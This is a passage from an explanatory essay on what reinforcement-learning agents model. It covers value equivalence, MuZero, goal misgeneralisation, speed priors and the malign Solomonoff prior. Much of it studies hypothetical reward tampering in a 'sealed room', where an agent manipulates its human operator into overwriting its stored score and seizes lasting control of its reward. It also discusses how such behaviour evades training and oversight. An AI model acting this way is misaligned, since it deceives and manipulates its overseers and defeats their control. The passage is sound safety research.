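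This local guarantee can be tighter than the global one. In one comparison at depth 100, it limited the error to 0.67 percentage points, while the bound of Richens and colleagues limited it to 5.31. The researchers then ran an agent in a 625-cell maze. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed their test, but it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

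The test needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass, so the accuracy of those that pass is partly built into the test. It also can't assess the agent's model of the other transitions, where poor behaviour could come from a bad model or from bad planning. But the maze does illustrate how an agent can be reliable on one task and fail at another in the same environment. An agent that learns from its own experience tends to develop this pattern because, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes, the data it generates improve its model mainly in the regions that matter for its decisions.

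### Agents with a single task

An agent with one task can ignore far more. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what its model has to get right. A value function gives the expected total reward from each state onwards if the agent follows some policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many planning methods compute such values step by step. They take the current estimates for the possible next states, average them using the model's probabilities, and add the immediate reward:

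updated value of s = expected [ reward + γ × value of the next state ]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two models are value-equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions therefore gets the same results from either model.

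Suppose a delivery robot leaves a junction by a red or a blue corridor, each with probability 0.5. Both lead to the depot, so each is worth 8 points. A model in which the robot always enters the red corridor is false, but it gives the correct average of 8. In a second task, the blue corridor is worth 10 points and the red one nothing. The true average is now 5, but the false model gives 0, so the false model is not equivalent to the true one across both tasks.

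Each additional independent value function rules out more models. With 20 states and 5 actions, the table of transition probabilities has 1,900 free numbers. Suppose the rewards are known and a model gives correct updates for five independent value functions, under policies that together cover every action. Up to 1,500 of those numbers can still be free. With 20 such functions, only the true table remains.

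The same researchers compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained in the usual way to predict the next state. They used three small problems: navigating four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, and the advantage was greatest when the models were too small to represent everything. A small model trained to predict the next state spreads its errors over the whole environment, including the parts that matter for the task.

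A sequel, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that the model give each policy its correct final value. For a single reward function, many models can meet this requirement even for every possible policy, and planning with any of those models yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. If a feature of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects value, it can behave in any way in the model.

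The test must cover every policy. If even one deterministic policy is left out, the model may assign it the wrong value, and that policy could be the best one available. In the sealed room, the local and wide models are value-equivalent for the policies the program has tried, but not for one that gets someone to alter the reward record.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known agent of this kind. MuZero turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and then updates that state for each move it considers. From each hidden state it predicts the immediate reward, the value of the position and the moves that its own search would favour. It is trained only to make these predictions match what happened in play and the results of the search. The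 hidden state need not match the real one, or contain enough information to redraw the screen.

MuZero had no built-in rules for how moves change the board, but it matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had those rules for Go, chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, with both scores measured from the level of random play. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with a perfect simulator, even when MuZero searched for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped much less and stopped helping at around 100 simulated sequences of moves, perhaps because the model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

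Grimm and colleagues later showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's training error also reduces an upper limit on its value-equivalence error. MuZero therefore approximates the value-equivalence principle in practice, but its model is not guaranteed to be perfectly equivalent.

### Sorting what the agent sees

A related approach sorts the agent's observations and discards what the agent doesn't need. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) use the example of a person who wants to let as much sunlight as possible into a room. Opening the curtain scares away a bird, and a plane flies past in the distance.

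| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can influence it | curtain | bird |
| The agent cannot influence it | weather | plane |

An agent deciding whether to open a curtain to let in more light needs to model only the curtain. The weather affects how much light comes in, but opening the curtain is always the best choice. Wang and colleagues' method learns a world-model with separate parts for different kinds of information, and penalises the part used for planning for every bit of information it contains about the observations. This pushes information that planning doesn't need into the other parts, which the planner ignores.

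An agent sometimes needs to model things it can't influence. A sailor, for example, can't change the wind but has to steer by it. The method therefore drops such a factor only if it evolves by itself, has no influence on the things the agent controls, and affects the reward only by adding to or subtracting from it. In the original experiments, the method did better than its competitors on simulated robot tasks with many kinds of distraction. But the 2024 paper *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* describes the method's performance with distractions as moderate and more variable.

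The bird is a side effect in the strict sense, since the agent causes it and the goal doesn't mention it. The method deliberately removes the bird from the planning model, because a model without it is just as good for planning how to let in light. Whether this is acceptable depends on who cares about the bird (see "What happens to effects that the model leaves out?").

### What recent agents model

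Many agents from 2025 and 2026 instead model far more than one task requires. A common design follows Dreamer 4, a world-model that learns from video. One network compresses each frame into a short code from which it can redraw the picture, and a second network predicts the next code from earlier codes and actions. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, point out that the first network learns without seeing any actions or rewards, so its training teaches it to keep whatever it needs to redraw the frame, but not to separate the curtain from the plane. The second network can then produce convincing video that doesn't reflect the agent's action.

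Jha and colleagues add the sorting afterwards. They keep the first network fixed, recode its output into the four groups in the table above, and retrain the second network to predict the new codes. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the average rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions of familiar tasks. Neither version did meaningfully better than random in four new environments. The gains were also uneven, with the score on one maze falling from 0.524 to 0.398 and the score on a pushing task ending up slightly below random. Sorting may help a broad model plan, but the improvements were small and the planner was still weak.

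Other designs keep reward prediction separate from the start. The agent in *Horizon Imagination* (2026) has a large general-purpose network for predicting observations and a small separate one for predicting rewards and the end of an episode. An engineer could in principle give the agent a new task by replacing the small network. Some systems learn to predict actions and observations together. Zhu explains that a single network can then choose an action, predict its result, or infer which action led from one observation to the next, depending on which part is missing from its input. Pretrained language models acquire broad knowledge from text about events and their consequences (Do language-model agents leave out the outside world?).

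Developers build broad world-models so that one system can handle many tasks. They don't know in advance which details those tasks will depend on, and video and text are plentiful. MuZero's approach suits a fixed game with a fixed score, but a new score could depend on details it discarded.

### How the two results fit together

The probability of achieving a goal is a kind of value, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Giving an agent more goals therefore has the same effect as adding value functions to the test for value equivalence. Many false models pass when there is only one goal, but adding enough varied goals rules out all but the true table, as in the example of the two corridors. Richens and colleagues find an accurate model because they start from an agent that already does well on a demanding set of goals.

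How much an agent must model depends more on the variety of its goals than on the variety of its behaviour. An agent can evaluate every possible policy for one reward function using any of many false models, as the 2021 result shows. It needs to know still more if it must adapt to changes in its environment. In earlier work, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must learn which variables cause which. An agent that only has to handle new goals in an unchanged environment can sometimes do without this causal knowledge, because the same probabilities can fit causation in either direction between two features of a state.

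These results set a minimum for what an agent must model, and an agent may model more. A network trained on one task may learn extra structure if a fuller model is easier for it to represent than a cut-down one (see "Why prefer the simplest model that fits the data?"). An agent built on a broad pretrained model starts with knowledge that its current task may never require.

### Which states the goals refer to

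The theorem's conclusion covers only the states used to define the goals. In the sealed room, those states might describe the text on the screen, the operator's reply and the score the operator types. A program that could steer the conversation towards any of a wide range of outcomes would then have to encode how the operator responds, but nothing about the street outside, the people the operator meets later or the physical memory that stores the score.

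To extend the theorem to those things, we would have to include them in the states and show that the program is competent at goals involving them, such as making the stored score differ from the typed one. We have no such evidence for a program trained only to earn high scores.

Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit the outside world poorly. The proof requires the agent to return to the same state and repeat the same action dozens or hundreds of times, so no action can have irreversible effects. An operator who leaves the room and sets up a process to overwrite the memory may do so only once. The theorem also assumes that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. If something outside the room can alter what happens inside, a description of the room alone doesn't meet this condition. Cifuentes allows for hidden states, but the goals must still refer to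 them.

Therefore, neither the theorem nor value equivalence can determine whether the program will adopt the local model or the wide one. In the local model, events outside the room have no effect on reward, like the bird, while in the wide model they affect it, like the curtain. A method that sorts variables by their effect on reward can't distinguish between the models, because it has to learn that effect from data that fit both.

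## Why can past data fail to separate two models?

Nobody has altered the computer's memory in the sealed room, so the program has no direct evidence for choosing between the local and wide models. Bayes' rule shows how much the rest of its data can help. Dividing the rule for model A by the rule for model B gives

w(A | history) / w(B | history) = [ w(A) / w(B) ] × [ P(history | A) / P(history | B) ]

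If both models gave the same probability to everything that happened, their likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The ratio of their posterior weights then equals the ratio of their prior weights, however many observations the history contains.

More data can still raise the weights of both models. Suppose the local model starts with a weight of 0.0004 and the wide model with 0.0001, while thousands of other models share the rest. As the data rule out the others, the two weights approach 0.8 and 0.2. The program becomes almost certain that one of the two models is right, but it learns nothing about which one, because the local model's weight stays four times the wide model's.

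The prior can therefore decide what the agent does. Suppose honest answers earn an average score of 0.7 under either model. The agent could instead give answers that lead the operator to have the memory altered. The operator scores these answers at 0.5, so this plan is worth 0.5 under the local model. Under the wide model, the alteration has a 90% chance of replacing every score with a 1, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. An agent that averages over the models, with weights of 0.8 on the local one and 0.2 on the wide one, values the plan at 0.59 and answers honestly. With the same history but a prior that reversed these weights, it would value the plan at 0.86 and try to tamper.

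A single act of tampering would separate the two models. Suppose the operator types 0.3 and someone overwrites it with a 1. If the local model allows for one recording error in a thousand, it gave this reward a probability of about 0.001, while a wide model that predicted the change gave it nearly 1. Odds of four to one for the local model would become 250 to one against it. If the overwrite succeeds, the result can only favour the wide model, because the program receives the number in memory as its reward.

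### The number on the box and the number in the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 paper on agents that intervene in the provision of reward bases a general argument on this ambiguity. Cohen and Hutter summarise it in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. They assume the box is perfect to rule out the possibility that the designers are rewarding the wrong thing.

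The agent's reward is the number on the box in the distal model and the number the camera records in the proximal model. These two numbers have always matched. In the sealed room, the typed score corresponds to the number on the box and the stored score to the number in the camera, so the local model is distal and the wide model is proximal.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind the argument and where some could fail.

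| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| It thinks of possible sources of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Agents designed to plan differently; Cohen has designed one |
| It does not find the distal model far more plausible from the start | Chess programs |
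| It can test the two models cheaply | Myopic agents, for whom a test takes up much of the time they care about |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward | A room secure enough to cut off its influence |
| It would beat people who tried to stop it, if winning is possible | Cohen gives no exception |

The chess exception depends on simplicity. A model in which winning earns reward needs only the rules of chess. The proximal alternative must also include a planet, a computer and some way for pawn moves to influence the people watching. Cohen expects the second model to be so implausible for a chess program that the program never spends any time on it. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers can add the proximal model with little extra complexity (see "Does simplicity favour leaving out the outside world?").

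The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose a test reduces the agent's reward by one unit but, if the proximal model is true, lets it earn an extra 0.3 at every later step. If the agent gives that model a weight of one in a thousand, the expected gain is 0.0003 per step, which takes about 3,300 steps to make up for the lost unit. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards wouldn't run the test.

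The test could be as simple as putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would then try to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever. More energy would always help it guard against asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so none would be left for growing food.

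Designers might run the test themselves by holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the "doesn't count" button. He thinks that enough complications like this might make the proximal model too implausible to consider, and would like someone to find out.

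Cohen also doubts that a less capable agent would tamper on a small scale, because people would switch it off and it would lose its future reward. If he is right, a record free of tampering is only weak evidence that a far-sighted agent holds the distal model.

### How often can a wrong model mislead?

Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) presented an early version of the sealed-room design for public discussion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that the design did not need special machinery to defeat models like the wide one. He argued that a wrong model does harm only when it changes what the agent does. To do that, it must predict something different from the intended model about an action the agent then takes. That prediction is on-policy, so the outcome tests it, and the wrong model loses weight. It can therefore mislead the agent only a finite number of times.

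Suppose the wide model leads the local one by 500 to one, and the agent plans with whichever is ahead. The agent tries to have the memory altered, but the attempt fails. The wide model had assigned failure a probability of 0.1 and the local model had assigned it nearly 1, so the lead shrinks to 50 to one. After three failures, the local model leads by two to one and the agent stops trying.

This reasoning limits the number of failed attempts. If an attempt succeeds, the wide model's prediction comes true and the local model loses weight instead. Even a failed attempt involves manipulating a person. Christiano acknowledged that long-run guarantees of this kind assume nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way.

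Cohen accepted that trial and error could produce the same theorem, but he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. He aimed to make the agent's off-policy predictions harmless without anyone testing them. In his design, a model like the wide one either starts with less weight or runs out of computing resources (see "Can a prior make an agent ignore the outside world?").

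Christiano was not convinced that this achieved the stronger aim. Other physical processes resemble the computer's memory closely enough to cause the same problem, and the proof excludes models based on them only in the long run. Cohen conceded that there might be a period before the agent was provably harmless. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that was likely to lead during that period, but he put little weight on this because it had taken him months to notice the memory-based model.

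### Does a trained agent seek reward at all?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) questions a premise of Cohen's argument. It argues that reward is a signal the training procedure uses to adjust a network, and that the network need not learn to pursue reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but training has never strengthened any tendency to pursue the button. If the robot's goal is to bin rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to pursue a different goal.

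A common counterargument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly pursue other things. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations before they arise.

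Turner's argument has limits. In 2023, Turner specified that the essay concerns policy-gradient methods, a family of model-free training methods. Turner accepts that AIXI would seek reward, and that training on a broad mix of tasks might encourage reward-seeking, since pursuing reward would help with all of them.

Cohen's main reply is about agents that face a broad mix of tasks. He told Hear This Idea that an agent moving through unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. That observation has a physical cause, and the agent could interfere with it. Cohen sees no real difference between an agent that wants to win at chess and one that is completely convinced that reward comes only from winning. The disagreement therefore matters more for agents that have to discover their goals as they go than for an agent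 with one fixed job.

Turner's and Cohen's accounts both leave the training data ambiguous. In Turner's, the ambiguity is about which goal the agent acquires, while in Cohen's it is about what the agent believes about its reward.

### Coins, cheese and the end of the level

Experiments from 2021 and 2022 show what small networks do with such ambiguous data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward, and in every training level it lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

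The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards throughout training, and the agents settled on "go right". But they missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so they had not ignored it completely. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further.

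"Go right" and "go to the wall" also fitted the training data equally well. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Another part of the same network estimates future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, although they were trained on the same experience.

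Researchers trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer marked the cheese's exact position.

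In another version, the agent learned to find a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the network and the way it learned.

These experiments show that a network can commit to one reading of ambiguous data without any sign that it is uncertain. They don't show that an agent will adopt the proximal model of its reward, because these agents had no explicit world-model and no beliefs about cameras or computer memory. Cohen regards committing to one reading in this way as a weakness that would limit an agent's abilities, since a rational agent would try one reading and switch if no reward came. The networks couldn't switch because they had stopped learning before the test. Even an agent that continues to learn can't tell which reading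 is correct until it takes an action that separates the two.

### When the telling cases are rare

An exact Bayesian learner needs only a few clear cases to decide between two models, however many uninformative ones surround them. Ordinary training can require many more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a short proof. Suppose an agent's total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a substitute require different behaviour on 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce an agent that fails on most levels where the goals differ, even when those levels are no longer rare.

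In their experiments, agents often needed a larger share of levels in which the two goals differed than the 2% that had helped in CoinRun. In two of three maze games, agents trained in the ordinary way pursued the substitute goal until the goals differed in about 10% of the levels. In the third, 1% was enough.

The researchers then tried training on levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so training shows it more of those levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the original levels were telling. The strongest version was given the best possible score for every level, and it worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. When the same method estimated the best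 score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. When no original level was telling, regret-based training worked only if the procedure could create telling levels by editing others.

This approach would be hard to apply in the sealed room. It requires designers to train the agent on the telling cases and reliably reward the intended goal in them. In the room, the telling cases are those where the typed and stored scores differ, and the program receives the stored score as its reward. More practice on those cases would therefore teach the program the wide model.

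### Perfect feedback on behaviour

Watching the agent for longer doesn't remove the difficulty either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives limits on what an observer can predict about an agent from its behaviour, assuming only that the agent is competent. The limits are looser if the agent is only approximately competent.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about feedback during training. The paper studies how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. Its example is a program that answers questions about weather reports. The developers can check the program's answers about temperature, rainfall and wind against the reports. They have no measurement of sunshine, but the program may be able to infer it from the other readings.

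Training might produce a program that reports its own best estimate, or one that works out which answer the developers' checking procedure would mark as correct. If every check during training is accurate, both programs give the same answers and earn the same reward. They can give different answers later, on a question where the checking procedure would be wrong.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest program, even if the feedback is perfect. This doesn't show that the dishonest program is more likely. The theorem applies to strategies that treat equally all agents that would perform optimally under any change to their environment. To avoid this limit, developers would need a strategy that favours some of these agents for reasons other than their behaviour in training, such as how simple their models are or how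 much computation they use.

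## Does simplicity favour leaving out the outside world?

A preference for simplicity may favour either a model of one room or a model of the room and everything around it, depending on how simplicity is measured. If only program length counts, a program that simulates the whole universe may be simpler than one that simulates just the room. The answer can change if computing steps or memory also count.

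### A universe and a pointer

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) considers defining a person's behaviour by finding the shortest program that reproduces it. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, that program will consist mostly of a description of the universe. It runs physics forward until the person appears, then reads off what the person does.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers a learner that has to predict what someone will type next. A program that simulates only the person and their surroundings has to start with a full description of both. The beginning of the universe may take far fewer bits to describe, and simulating physics from there produces the Earth, the person and the keyboard without making the program longer. This program would take absurdly long to run, but the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. Xu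 expects the instructions for finding the keyboard in the simulated universe to be very complicated, but thinks the whole program could still be the shortest.

Specifying one place in an enormous space takes relatively few bits, because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of places. Picking one item out of 10^240 takes about 800 bits. The program also needs rules for recognising a typed score among simulated particles. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe program uses 2,000 bits for the laws and starting conditions and another 8,000 to find the sealed room and read the score, for a total of 10,000. A separate account of the room has to describe an adult who reads English and judges answers, which might take a billion bits. Judged by length alone, the universe program is therefore much simpler.

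Nobody knows the real figures, and the argument depends on the physics. If chance events shaped the Earth's history, the program also has to specify their outcomes, which takes one extra bit for each event that had a 50% chance of happening. Enough such events would cancel the whole advantage.

A local model can also contain the outside world. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe both models of the sealed room as simulations of the whole world. The local model returns each score as soon as the simulated operator types it, before anything can leave the room. The wide model simulates another year first, then returns whatever number is in the computer's memory.

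These two programs differ only in what they read and when, so their lengths differ by perhaps a few dozen bits, and either could be the shorter. Expanding a model of the room alone into a wide model would take far more, because it would have to add the street, the operator's later life and anyone who might get at the computer. So if a learner's program already models the outside world for other reasons, making the reward depend on that world adds very little to the program's length.

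### Charging for time and memory

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior that favours data with a fast description over data with a short one. The reasoning in *The New AI* is that if some machine generated our observations, that machine probably had limited computing resources. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a close relative of Schmidhuber's speed prior:

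S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), summed over all programs p that output x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to produce x. The penalty for a program is therefore ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) bits, and doubling its running time increases the penalty as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's original prior is the same up to a constant factor, except that it counts each bit of length twice.

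Filan and colleagues prove that their prior assigns a total probability of at most 1/t to the sequences that no program can compute within t steps. A learner using this prior makes few errors on a sequence that some deterministic program can generate in a reasonable time, as their number grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The prior is still impractical, since the general method for computing it takes doubly exponential time.

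Such a prior does not rule out simulating the universe, because a logarithmic penalty is very mild. If the simulation takes 10^120 steps, the penalty is only 399 bits, and in the example above the universe program was almost a billion bits shorter than its rival. Filan and colleagues also prove that much slower programs lose all their influence in the long run. But that result requires the slower program to become ever slower relative to its rival, so it does not apply to a program that is always 10^105 times slower.

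Quantum mechanics may change this, because simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer takes exponential time, as the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out in the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. If a universe of 10^80 particles needs 2^(10^80) steps, even a logarithmic penalty on running time comes to 10^80 bits, which effectively rules out an exact simulation.

Cohen's priors from 2019 charge for every step instead of every doubling. In simplified form,

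w(model) ∝ 2^(−L(model)) × β^(steps per episode)

where β is a number slightly below 1. A space penalty has the same form, with memory cells in place of steps:

w(model) ∝ 2^(−L(model)) × β^(memory cells)

With β = 0.999, each step or cell adds about 0.0014 bits to a model's total. The table compares the measures on three models of the operator's scores, again with invented figures. The universe program is 10,000 bits long and needs 10^120 steps and 10^90 memory cells. A detailed simulation of the room is a billion bits long and needs 10^15 steps and 10^12 cells. A rough model of the operator's habits is a million bits long and needs 10^9 steps and 10^7 cells. Each entry is a model's total in bits, and each measure favours the model with the lowest total.

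| What the learner counts | Universe and pointer | Detailed room | Rough model of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10,000 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Length and the logarithm of steps | 10,399 | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Length and every step | 1.4 × 10^117 | 1.4 trillion | 2.4 million |
| Length and every memory cell | 1.4 × 10^87 | 2.4 billion | 1.01 million |

A penalty for every step or cell rules out the universe program, but it also favours the rough model, which predicts less accurately. If the detailed simulation saved one bit per episode on the data, it would still need about 1.4 trillion episodes to overtake the rough model under the per-step penalty. A milder penalty, with β = 1 − 10^(−12), adds only about 1,400 bits for the detailed simulation's steps, but still adds about 10^108 bits for the universe program's.

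Choosing β is risky, however. Dai noted in the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* discussion that with a very severe penalty, the best model copies random bits, because that takes almost no time. As the penalty gets milder, the agent becomes more useful, and at some point it may become dangerous. Cohen suggested starting with a severe penalty and relaxing it. Dai replied that designers would still need to know where the safe range ended, and that they couldn't safely find out by trial and error. A fixed penalty also doesn't keep slow models out forever, because the learner penalises a model only once for its steps per episode, while the model's gains in accuracy add up over every episode.

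Another problem is that these penalties discourage detail more than scope. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses the hypothesis that the Earth is a zoo inside some larger world. A learner can reason abstractly about how likely this is without simulating the larger world, so a speed prior may penalise the hypothesis less than the size of that world suggests.

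In the sealed room, too, a wide model can consist of the rough model of the operator plus a rule that someone may later overwrite the stored score, without simulating the street. Suppose the rule adds 200 bits and a thousand steps. With β = 0.999, this wide model starts about 201 bits behind the otherwise identical local model, and the gap remains as long as the two predict the same data. Simplicity therefore favours the local model here, but almost all of the gap comes from the length of one rule, and it could disappear if the learner already had a convenient way to refer to the computer's memory.

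### Computing before the clock starts

The first version of Cohen's prior, from early 2019, had a loophole. It weighted a world-model by the length of the shortest program that could write the model out. It also penalised the model for the steps it took in each episode, but not for the steps spent writing it out.

Christiano pointed out the consequence in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Suppose the intended model, a faithful simulation of the physics, takes at least 10^15 steps per episode. A factor of 0.999 per step then multiplies its weight by about exp(−10^12). Another program could do the same physics in advance, computing the predictions for every possible sequence of actions and observations in each of the first N episodes and storing them in a lookup table. The resulting model only has to look up the answer, so the time penalty barely reduces its weight.

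The prior depends on the length of the program that generates the table, not on the table's size. The table would be enormous, because ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10^20 action sequences for a single episode. But the program that generates it is only a few bits longer than the physics itself, plus the bits needed to specify N.

For the intended model to win, specifying N would have to take about 10^12 bits. A huge number such as 10^(10^10) can have a short description, so raising N doesn't automatically make the program long. Christiano estimated that the speed penalty would have no effect until N exceeded the largest number that a program of about 10^12 bits can produce. No agent will ever complete that many episodes, so the prior would behave much like one that counts only length, and a universe program could do all its computation before its running time began to count.

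Cohen accepted the objection, and in May 2019 replaced the prior with one based on the number of states in the machine that runs the model. The number of states determines how many separate rules the machine has. Up to constants, the new prior in the paper by Cohen and colleagues gives a machine with S states a weight of about S^(−S) × β^(steps per episode). Relying on a huge table now lowers a model's weight, because the machine needs either more states to hold the table in its rules or more steps to build it as it runs. Each model can take only a fixed number of extra steps without losing weight.

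This version also used the speed penalty to separate the local and wide models. The operator sometimes had to take a drug that causes amnesia before leaving, and this was decided at random. A wide model that runs its simulation ahead has to predict whether the operator will remember the conversation. Cohen and colleagues assume that every wrong prediction wastes at least a fixed number of computation steps, and prove that with a severe enough penalty the local model is eventually favoured over the wide one.

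In February 2020, Cohen replaced the prior again and dropped the amnesia. The new argument relies on how much memory a model needs (see "Can a prior make an agent ignore the outside world?").

### Reasoners inside a short program

A short program that predicts well can also cause trouble in another way. Christiano mentioned in a 2011 essay that a simulator with far greater resources could alter a simulated person's surroundings and so control the result. He developed this into a full argument in 2016, which Xu expanded.

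The argument starts with simple universes such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Programmers have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes (range 10 to 1,000) would be enough for the rules, a starting pattern from which intelligent life would eventually evolve, and an instruction for reading out some of the cells.

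Beings in such a universe could discover its laws and realise that a short program generates it. They might conclude that their universe has some weight in the prior of learners elsewhere, and that those learners use the prior to make decisions. If they wanted to influence those decisions, they would look for the cells that a short program would be most likely to read. They would write accurate predictions of the learner's data in those cells, so that the program that generates their universe and reads the cells gained weight. Then they would write a false prediction when the learner faced a decision they cared about.

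In the sealed room, the beings might predict the operator's scores correctly for years. They might then predict a perfect score for an answer the program had never given, one that would lead the operator to build something the beings wanted. The false prediction is off-policy, so they lose no weight for it until the program acts on it. Even if the program gives that answer only once, that could be enough for the operator to build it.

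Xu uses an invented programming language to illustrate why a shortest program might take such a roundabout route. The language is Python, except that every character outside quotation marks must be typed ten times. Python has a command that runs any text in quotation marks as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to call that command and put ordinary Python inside the quotation marks. If the invented language had safety features that Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would have them.

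A description of our own universe plus a pointer is also short, so the beings need an advantage over it. According to Xu, their advantage is that they don't try to predict everything. They can ignore learners whose version of the prior gives the beings' universe little weight. If only one universe in a million to a billion uses a suitable version, this focus is worth 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, ignoring the rest is worth another 10. A pointer to the room has to include such facts, while the beings can work them out. These numbers are guesses, and the conclusion is sensitive to them.

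One objection is that a program that predicts honestly at first and later predicts dishonestly must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu replies that the change follows from what the beings want, so nobody has to write it into the program, just as nobody has to write a war into the laws of physics. Xu also considers whether rival groups of beings would cancel each other out. They might not, because the weight of a universe falls so quickly with its complexity that one simple universe might dominate any particular decision.

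A harder problem for the beings is that they can't see which cells the program reads. Xu suggests that they could use many likely places at once. But the rule that selects the output need not be connected to anything visible in their universe. If it isn't, their guesses may be no better than chance, however intelligent they are.

### Does a charge for speed keep them out?

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai argues that a speed penalty might not be a good defence, even though evolving a civilisation takes a very long time. If our physics takes exponentially long to simulate on an ordinary computer, the penalty puts the intended model at a huge disadvantage. The leading model might instead be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on such a computer and invents fast methods for predicting the operator. Cohen gave this comment the largest of the small cash prizes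 he had offered for good ones.

Cohen replied that if the aliens use some fast method A, the learner's list of models also contains A by itself. A program that simulates aliens who decide to run A and later turn against the learner takes more steps than A alone, so it ranks below A.

Dai answered that A alone might be much longer. Writing down a fast method for predicting a human could take far more bits than describing a being with a reason to invent one. Dai compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence that wants to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem along the way would be much longer.

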